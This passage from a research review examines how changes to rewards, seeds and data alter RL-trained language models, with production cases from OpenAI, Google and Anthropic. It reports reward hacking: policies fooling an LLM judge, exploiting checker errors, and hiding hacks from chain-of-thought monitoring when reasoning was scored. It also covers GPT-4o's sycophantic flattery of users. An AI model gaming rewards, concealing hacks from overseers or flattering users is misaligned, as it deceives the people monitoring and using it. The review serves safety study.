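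Lin and colleagues' own method keeps joint training but gives one domain a larger weight at each step. If the previous step made a token in that domain's answers less likely, a small penalty discourages the current step from making it more likely again. On the 30-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score from 43.0 with plain GRPO to 48.2, mostly through better results on code. On Qwen3-8B-Base, it reached 37.4, only slightly above the 37.0 from GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty of 0.001.

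### Abrupt failures

A few results in these papers are too large to look like a gradual response to the mixture. The most dramatic comes from an ablation by Lin and colleagues, who weighted every domain equally but kept the penalty. The average score of Qwen3-8B-Base fell from 37.4 to 18.2, below the 22.4 it had scored before training, and its mathematics score fell from 31.1 to 6.2. The spread of the penalty was only 3% of that of the advantages. Assigning the penalty to tokens at random caused almost the same drop, whereas removing it left the average at 36.0.

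A more likely cause of this collapse than near-ties is that the penalty always pushes in one direction, so its effect can build up over many steps until training breaks down. A policy that jumps between two nearly equal optima loses very little training reward, but this model became much worse at the mathematics it was training on. Small changes can therefore have large effects through the training process itself, even when the best policy has hardly changed.

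*To Mix or To Merge* reports a side effect of joint training that fits the theory better. Each model read its own reasoning and judged whether its answer was correct. The starting model scored 83.3 on this test, the merged model 82.3 and the distilled model 81.0, but the jointly trained model scored only 58.1, and 27.5 on instruction-following problems. Yet the joint and distilled models were almost equal on the ordinary benchmarks. They differed greatly only in a skill that no reward measured, as two policies with nearly equal rewards could. However, joint training and distillation are very different procedures, so this comparison doesn't test the effect of a small change.

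The order of training can matter even more than the mixture. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that training on one domain after another erodes earlier gains, and Cai and colleagues found an extreme case. They trained Qwen on the same three domains in two different orders:

| Order | Mathematics | Chat | Instruction following | General knowledge and logic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat, mathematics, instruction following | 59.9 | 31.5 | 39.2 | 30.4 |
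| Mathematics, chat, instruction following | 0.9 | 20.3 | 26.2 | 35.3 |

A score of 0.9 in mathematics suggests that the model had stopped giving answers in a format the checker could read. It did better than the other model on general knowledge and logic, so it had probably not forgotten how to reason. Cai and colleagues had seen a similar problem in earlier trials, where mathematics scores dropped sharply during later chat training unless the mathematics reward had required a strict format. Both orders used the same three domains and ended with the same reward for instruction following, so the difference must come from the order itself or from chance, and a gap of 59 points is hard to explain by chance.

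## Random rewards and repeated runs as checks on the claim

If small changes to a reward often produced very different models, much larger changes should do so almost every time. Experiments with random and deliberately wrong rewards test this prediction. Repeated runs of a single training recipe show how much two models can differ when the reward stays the same.

### Learning mathematics from coin tosses

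Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on the same problems with five different rewards. Before training, it solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. The gains were:

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in points |
| --- | --- |
| A correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
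| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | +13.8 |

By Xu's measure, replacing the first reward with the third is as large a change as a pass/fail reward allows, because the reward for correct answers drops from 1 to 0 and the reward for some wrong answers rises from 0 to 1. Yet the final scores differed by only 5 points.

The two models differed more in behaviour than in scores. After 150 steps, 47% of the answers from the model trained on correct rewards contained Python code, compared with 86% from the model trained on wrong answers. Neither model could run the code, but both wrote it and its supposed output as part of their reasoning. The experiment is therefore evidence against large changes in scores, but not against large changes in behaviour.

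The gains also depended on the model and the test. With random and wrong rewards, the accuracy of Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or fell. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the Qwen model, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

A coin-toss reward gives every answer the same expected reward, so where training ends depends on the starting model, the update rule and chance. Shao and colleagues suspect that GRPO's clipping explains the gain from random rewards. On average, random rewards push a token's probability up as often as down. But once the probability has risen 20% above its old value, clipping blocks further upward pushes and still allows downward ones. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches this limit at 0.024, while a token at 0.85 can never reach it, because its limit would be 1.02. Common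 habits therefore tend to become more common. This model often wrote Python, and its answers with Python were correct far more often than the rest. With clipping switched off, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and the results varied widely between seeds.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation, arguing that the clipping effect is too weak to matter and that random rewards do less harm to stronger models because fewer of their answers are wrong. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the results to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. On newly generated arithmetic problems, the same Qwen model improved steadily only with correct rewards. Random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards made performance collapse. The small gaps in the table may therefore be due more to contamination of MATH-500 than to the rewards.

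The effect of random rewards also depends on the prompts. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) used random rewards to train models on either 100 mathematics prompts or 10,000 varied ones. Training on the mathematics prompts could improve a model's mathematics if it already tended to answer correctly, while training on the varied prompts made outputs more random and weakened the model's abilities. The data mixture therefore had a large effect even with an uninformative reward, although the two sets differed in size as well as breadth.

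### Identical rewards, different starting models

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, isolated the effect of the starting model. They took two checkpoints (saved copies) of OLMo 2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, after it had read another 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. They stored answers from each checkpoint, assigned rewards at random, and trained both checkpoints on exactly the same answers and rewards. Each row of the table covers 16 runs, tested on arithmetic word problems:

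| Answers from | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain in points | Accuracy of best run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more in both comparisons, but the second is more convincing. The first is weak evidence because one run rose by 66.5 points, which accounts for nearly all of the average gain of 4.5 points. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average, no more than the earlier checkpoint did.

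The spread within each row matters more for sensitivity. Depending on the set of coin tosses, a model either barely improved or solved 80% of the problems. Correct rewards reduced this variation but did not remove it. In a separate experiment with four seeds, correct rewards raised the earlier checkpoint's score from 2.5% to between 61.5% and 90.5%, depending on the seed.

### How much noise training tolerates

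Random rewards contain no information about correctness. Other experiments start with a correct reward and add a known amount of error. A false positive rewards a wrong answer, and a false negative rejects a correct one. If these happen at random with rates a and b, a wrong answer earns a on average and a correct one earns 1 − b, so the gap between them is

J = 1 − a − b.

As long as J is above zero, correct answers still earn a higher average reward than wrong ones, and the same average reward as each other. The noise therefore doesn't change the optimal policies and mainly slows learning. Noise is a poor test of Xu's theorems because it doesn't change the near-ties, whereas a modified reward model favours the same answers every time.

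Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short Python programs, with three tests per problem. In their main experiment, they reversed every test result for some groups of answers, which turns each advantage in those groups into its negative. Reversing 20% of the groups leaves 60% of the original training signal on average, because the reversed 20% cancels another 20%. With three to six runs per setting, the average score stayed within 1 point of the noise-free result up to 20% noise and within about 2 points at 30%, then dropped substantially at 40%. The confidence interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be larger than 1 point.

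Reversing the results for individual answers hurt performance more than reversing them for whole groups. At a reversal rate of only 10%, the best score fell from 90.0% to an average of 86.4% over two noisy runs. Noise in individual results can change the order of answers within a group, whereas noise applied to the whole group either preserves the order or reverses it entirely.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) also flipped rewards for individual answers, with five runs per setting, and Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, summarise its results with those of 57 other studies. These figures come from their review:

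| Error in the reward | Accuracy with correct rewards | Accuracy with errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewards flipped on 40% of mathematics questions (Lv and colleagues) | 75.9% | 72.0% |
| Random errors in code rewards, J = 0.3 (*Rate or Fate?*) | 20.8% | 14.6% to 16.0% |
| Wrong answers rewarded if they contain "python" (Egashira and colleagues) | 85.6% | 0.6% |

The last row shows why the error rate is a poor guide to the harm. A wrong answer containing "python" gets the same reward as a correct one and is much easier to write, so the policy learned to exploit the error. It did not learn to do so when the same kind of error occurred only half the time. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker makes mistakes than on whether the policy can find and repeat them. Models also differ in how much error they tolerate. In Lv and colleagues' study, a Llama model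 collapsed when only 30% of the questions had flipped rewards.

Noise can also damage abilities that the training reward does not measure. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tested a 10% false-positive rate and a 20% false-negative rate in mathematics over five seeds. Correcting the updates for the known error rates brought average results close to those with clean rewards. But according to Gupta and Joshi, uncorrected noise in this study lowered a small Llama model's score on a general science test from 73.9 to 43.9.

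Replacing one checker with another is closer to what laboratories do. In one case Gupta and Joshi describe, a far more accurate checker for mathematics raised the trained model's score by only 0.8 points. Making a reward much more accurate can therefore have little effect on the score.

### The spread between runs of one recipe

In reinforcement learning, a new seed changes the order of the prompts and the sampled answers. Three papers repeated GRPO training with three seeds: *QLPO* (2026) and *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) for mathematics, and *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) for code. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) did the same with training recipes devised by AI agents. The standard deviations between runs were:

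| Source | Parameters | Runs | Standard deviation in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *QLPO* | 3 billion | 3 | 0.7 |
| *QLPO* | 7 billion | 3 | 0.5 |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 1.5 and 7 billion | 3 | 0.5 and 0.4 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 7 billion | 3 | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 32 billion | 3 | Below 0.5 |
| Plesner and colleagues, no noise | 8 billion | 4 | 1.3 |
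| *ParetoRSI-Gym* | 4 billion | 3 | Mostly 1 to 3, at most 6.9 |

The smallest values are partly due to averaging. Both mathematics papers average five or six benchmarks, which smooths out variation, while *ParetoRSI-Gym* reports each domain separately. Three runs also give a very rough estimate of the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a measured value of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 3.

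Repeated runs can differ much more in answer length than in accuracy. In *QLPO*, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy averaged 68.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, but its average answer length varied by 1,076 tokens around 9,256, or about 12%. The smaller model showed the same pattern. Two runs with nearly equal accuracy could therefore produce models whose answers differ noticeably in length.

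Some training recipes usually work but occasionally fail, so a standard deviation describes their results poorly. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) taught models to reason in Greek by supervised fine-tuning, which uses worked examples instead of rewards. They spent weeks building new datasets to fix what looked like a loss of accuracy. Then they retrained one configuration, changing only the random seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a wider range than any difference they had been trying to explain.

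Most of the variation was in logic questions with the possible answers true, false and unknown. In one case, a new seed with the same data and rewards cut the share of true statements that the model labelled "true" from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it now tended to answer "unknown". Its results on the other two classes stayed the same. A near-tie between two answers could produce this kind of switch.

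Reinforcement learning can fail just as unevenly across runs. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a language model judged answers to math problems. In five of ten runs, the policy learned to fool the judge and collapsed, mostly into writing empty answers. If someone ran this recipe once before and once after a small change to the judge, there would be a 50% chance of one success and one collapse even if the change had no effect.

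### What a gap between two runs means

Suppose runs of one recipe vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of √2 × 2, or about 2.8 points. A 4-point gap between two single runs is only 1.4 standard deviations, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 16% of the time. With five runs of each recipe, the same gap between the averages is 3.2 standard deviations, which would rarely occur by chance.

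Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for the number of runs needed per recipe. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, when runs have a standard deviation of σ, it is about

n = 2 · (3.24 · σ / Δ)².

For σ = 2 and Δ = 4, this gives six runs. For their largest effect, 6.3 points with σ = 4.4, it gives 11, which was more than they could run. *What Broke & Why* similarly says that a 2-point gain from reinforcement learning is not defensible with one seed.

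Using the same seeds for both recipes can reduce the number of runs needed. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, a new method beat GRPO on the smaller model by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points when runs were paired by seed. The standard deviation of these differences is 0.2, but it would have been about 0.8 if the runs had been independent.

Xu's gap of several points might well be real despite the spread between seeds, because larger models varied less in *Correctness vs Efficiency* and Xu's model had 72 billion parameters. But most of these repeated runs tested mathematics and code, and safety scores could vary more. Liu and colleagues made a stronger case for their training method by repeating it five times.

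### Why identical recipes diverge

Training runs with the same seed can still produce different models. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and graphics chips do not always use the same order. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) describes training with a fixed seed but warns that a new run on another system may not produce identical parameters, because the chips were not forced to compute in a repeatable way.

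A rounding error matters once it changes a token, because the model then generates the rest of the answer from different text. Suppose a training step has 512 answers of 5,000 tokens each, and rounding changes one token in a million. More than 90% of steps would then contain at least one changed token. The changed answer may earn a different reward, which alters the advantages of its whole group and the policy that generates the next batch.

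Rounding also causes a mismatch within a single run. Developers usually generate answers with one program, built for speed, and compute updates with another. The two programs give slightly different probabilities for the same token, so the updates are computed as if the answers came from a slightly different policy. If every token's probability were off by 0.1% in the same direction, the probability of a 5,000-token answer would be off by a factor of about 148. Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel, typically leaving the answer's probability off by about 7%.

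Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, trace the mismatch to BF16, a widely used number format that covers a large range but keeps few digits. FP16 uses the same amount of memory, but its rounding errors are about an eighth as large. Switching to FP16 almost removed the mismatch and made training more stable across several models and algorithms. A laboratory that updates its software and its reward model at the same time could therefore mistake a numerical effect for a response to the new reward.

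### A fair test of sensitivity

A fair test would keep the software and data fixed and train several policies under each of three conditions:

| Condition | What its policies would show |
| --- | --- |
| Original reward model | Ordinary variation between runs |
| Reward model retrained with only a new seed | The effect of retraining alone |
| Reward model retrained with the modification | The effect of retraining and the modification together |

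The second condition matters because Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models differing only by seed often choose different answers. If policies in the second condition differ from the originals as much as those in the third do, the modification had no effect beyond that of retraining. Both retrained conditions should use several reward models, since differences caused by a single unusual one could be mistaken for an effect of the modification.

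Three runs per condition would be too few for a simple check that does not assume the results follow a bell curve. Researchers could pool the runs from two conditions, divide them into two equal groups in every possible way, and see whether the real division gives the largest difference. Six runs can form two groups of three in only 10 ways, so the real division would give the largest difference by chance 10% of the time. With four runs per condition there are 35 ways, so the chance falls to about 3%.

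Researchers also need to measure the size of the reward change on answers from both the start and the end of training. Gupta and Joshi recommend the same for the errors of answer checkers.

Such a test would be feasible for a small model. Shao and colleagues' runs each took about 24 hours on eight GPUs, so six runs for each of the three conditions would take about 3,500 GPU hours. Training reward models would add to this, and a model the size of Xu's would take far more computing time.

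Benchmark scores alone would miss much of the change. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of models trained on their own majority answers, in which the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose. A better comparison would sample perhaps 20 answers to each of several hundred prompts, sort them into types such as refusals and full answers, and calculate the total variation distance between the policies for each prompt. Two policies from the same condition would also show some distance, partly because 20 answers give only a rough estimate, so the distance between conditions would have to be larger than that to count as evidence of an effect. The distances would also show whether the changes are concentrated on prompts with near-ties.

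## Reward changes in released and production models

Companies that run the largest models seldom publish results from repeated training runs, but they sometimes explain why a released model misbehaved. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used in early 2025. OpenAI added a reward based on users' ratings when training the update, then withdrew it within days of release because the model had become far too eager to please.

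### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing its GPT‑4o update on Friday, April 25. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had noticed a problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

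In that first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later it published a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). There, OpenAI explained that it trains its models on several reward signals, which cover such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory of earlier conversations and the freshness of its data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

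Adding a reward can weaken the influence of an existing one whose weight stays the same. If the primary signal is the only reward, its correlation with the advantage is 1. If OpenAI added a second, unrelated reward with the same weight and spread, that correlation would fall to 0.71. If the two rewards instead had a correlation of −0.5, because users often liked flattering answers that the primary signal scored low, the primary signal's correlation with the advantage would fall to 0.5. OpenAI has not published the weights or the correlations, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

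OpenAI also says that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. A near-tie in reward could explain this. Suppose a candid answer leads a flattering one by 0.10 in combined reward, and the feedback signal and the other changes each cut this lead by 0.06. Either cut alone leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.04, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.02, so the best policy switches. Sycophancy could also have grown a little with each change, without any such switch, until people found it intolerable. OpenAI's statements fit both explanations and include no measurements of sycophancy that could distinguish them.

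Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The user test was weaker evidence than it appeared, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get good ratings of this kind. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update based on the user test and later called this the wrong decision.

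The episode is good evidence that a change in training can alter a model's character at full scale without showing up in the usual scores, but much weaker evidence that a small change in reward was the cause. OpenAI expected a "fairly subtle" update, but adding a new reward is not a small change unless its weight is low. Several things also changed at once, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had tested the changes separately, so it may well have had models with only one change each. Measuring sycophancy in those models would have been a useful control.

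### Testing the parts and releasing the whole

OpenAI builds each of these updates from many small adjustments, which it tests separately and then combines. The Allen Institute for AI similarly judged the datasets for Olmo 3 one at a time.

Testing ten adjustments separately takes ten tests, whereas testing every combination of two or more would take 1,013, including 45 for the pairs alone. Separate testing works well when effects add up, because even a harmful combination is then predictable. It works badly near a threshold, as in the example of the two cuts of 0.06. A test of the combined model can catch such a problem if it measures the right behaviour.

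### How a personality reward spread goblins

In OpenAI's second case, the reward was much narrower and the investigation was better. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was even larger with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose.

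ChatGPT's Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses contained about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. This is partly because the system prompt asked for playful language. To look for other causes, the investigators compared answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned the creatures.

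OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that produces this percentage is 21, with 16 favouring the creatures. If the reward had no preference and the datasets were independent, 16 or more of the 21 would favour the creatures by chance about 1.3% of the time, so the preference was probably real. OpenAI reports how often the reward favoured creatures but not by how much, so the size of the preference is unclear.

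The preference need not have been large. When a playful answer with a goblin is as correct and helpful as one without, even a slight preference determines which scores higher. Over many training steps, the effect can become obvious. For example, if each step multiplied the odds of a goblin by 1.001, 3,000 steps would multiply them by about 20.

The more surprising finding is that goblins also became more common without the Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI applied the reward only when that prompt was present, so the model had a clear label telling it when playfulness would pay. The best policy could have used goblins for Nerdy users alone. But the other rewards presumably had little to say about goblins in ordinary answers, so nothing pushed back when the shared parameters carried the habit over. (The same proportion can mean very different amounts. A doubling might take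 Nerdy answers from 2% to 4% and other answers from 0.02% to 0.04%.)

OpenAI thinks its training data then amplified the habit. Developers often reuse a model's answers as worked examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a search of GPT-5.5's examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as unusually many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Training on such examples would make the next model more likely to use these words before reinforcement learning started, and its answers could then be added to the next set of examples.

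OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to give Codex, its coding agent, an instruction against mentioning them. Restoring the old reward may therefore not be enough to undo a reward change if the training data still contain answers written under the new one.

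This is stronger evidence about cause than the GPT-4o case, because OpenAI compared scores for the same tasks and tracked the word with and without the prompt. It is also evidence against a sudden jump, at least for this habit, because mentions of goblins increased over several releases. OpenAI contrasts this gradual increase with bugs that show up as an abrupt change in a test score or training metric. Retraining the model on the same data without the Nerdy reward would have shown how much of the increase the reward caused directly.

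### Rewards that reached the written reasoning

Google has published a case with something closer to a control. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. In one of Google's training runs, the scoring also counted this reasoning, which put direct pressure on what the model wrote there.

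Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They come from a small run that was not part of any production model:

| Measure | Change during training |
| --- | --- |
| Words associated with hacking | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

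If the second row is a fair measure of how many hacks there were, every 1,000 hacks at the start became about 1,260 by the end, although the first row alone would make it look as if the model was behaving better. On that basis, silent hacks roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459, while openly mentioned ones fell from 888 to about 801. This 10% fall is much smaller than the 61% drop in vocabulary, so the model may also have discussed each hack more briefly, or used such words less in answers that contained no hack.

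As in OpenAI's coding experiments, a tie between open and concealed cheating would explain why even slight pressure on the reasoning favoured silence.

In a comparable Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes it much more likely that the pressure on the reasoning caused the 61% fall in the other run. One comparison does not show how much such mentions vary between seeds, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes Google's policy for its production models, which is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal.

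Something similar happened by accident at Anthropic, in models it did release. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes the company's disclosures (CoT stands for "chain of thought", the written reasoning). A technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had affected less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training.

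Exposing the reasoning to a reward function changes the reward only if the score depends on that reasoning. A program that compares a final number with a reference answer gives the same score whatever the reasoning contains, but a language model acting as judge might mark an answer down for a suspicious thought. Redwood suggests checking for this by altering only the reasoning and seeing whether the score changes. It also thinks that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught the larger error. With 8% of episodes affected, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one of them, but at a rate of 0.01% the chance is only about 1%.

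Nobody has shown what these errors did to Anthropic's models. Ryan, who wrote part of Redwood's analysis, guesses that Claude models reveal less of their thinking than OpenAI's models do, mostly because of other features of Anthropic's training. There is no published version of Mythos Preview trained without the error for comparison, so the disclosures are evidence that accidental reward changes happen in production, but they reveal hardly anything about the effects.

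### How much depends on the reward at all

A model's behaviour also depends on what it learned before reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports in *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team did not expect this result and does not claim that it holds for other model families. If it holds for Gemini, a small change to the safety reward may affect the model's safety less than a small change to the fine-tuning examples.

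The goblin habit complicates this division because a reward can shape answers that later become worked examples for supervised fine-tuning. A researcher who compared GPT-5.5 before and after reinforcement learning might attribute the habit to supervised fine-tuning and miss the reward that encouraged it in earlier models.

Better measurements during training would help trace such causes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. For GPT-4o, it would have been useful to measure how strongly each reward separately pushed the model towards flattering answers throughout training.

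The known failures, however well measured, cannot show how often small reward changes cause trouble, because companies investigate when users complain or employees notice something odd and have little reason to write about an adjustment that changed nothing. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, which often combined many adjustments. In its two statements, OpenAI explained one rollback but did not report how the other adjustments turned out.
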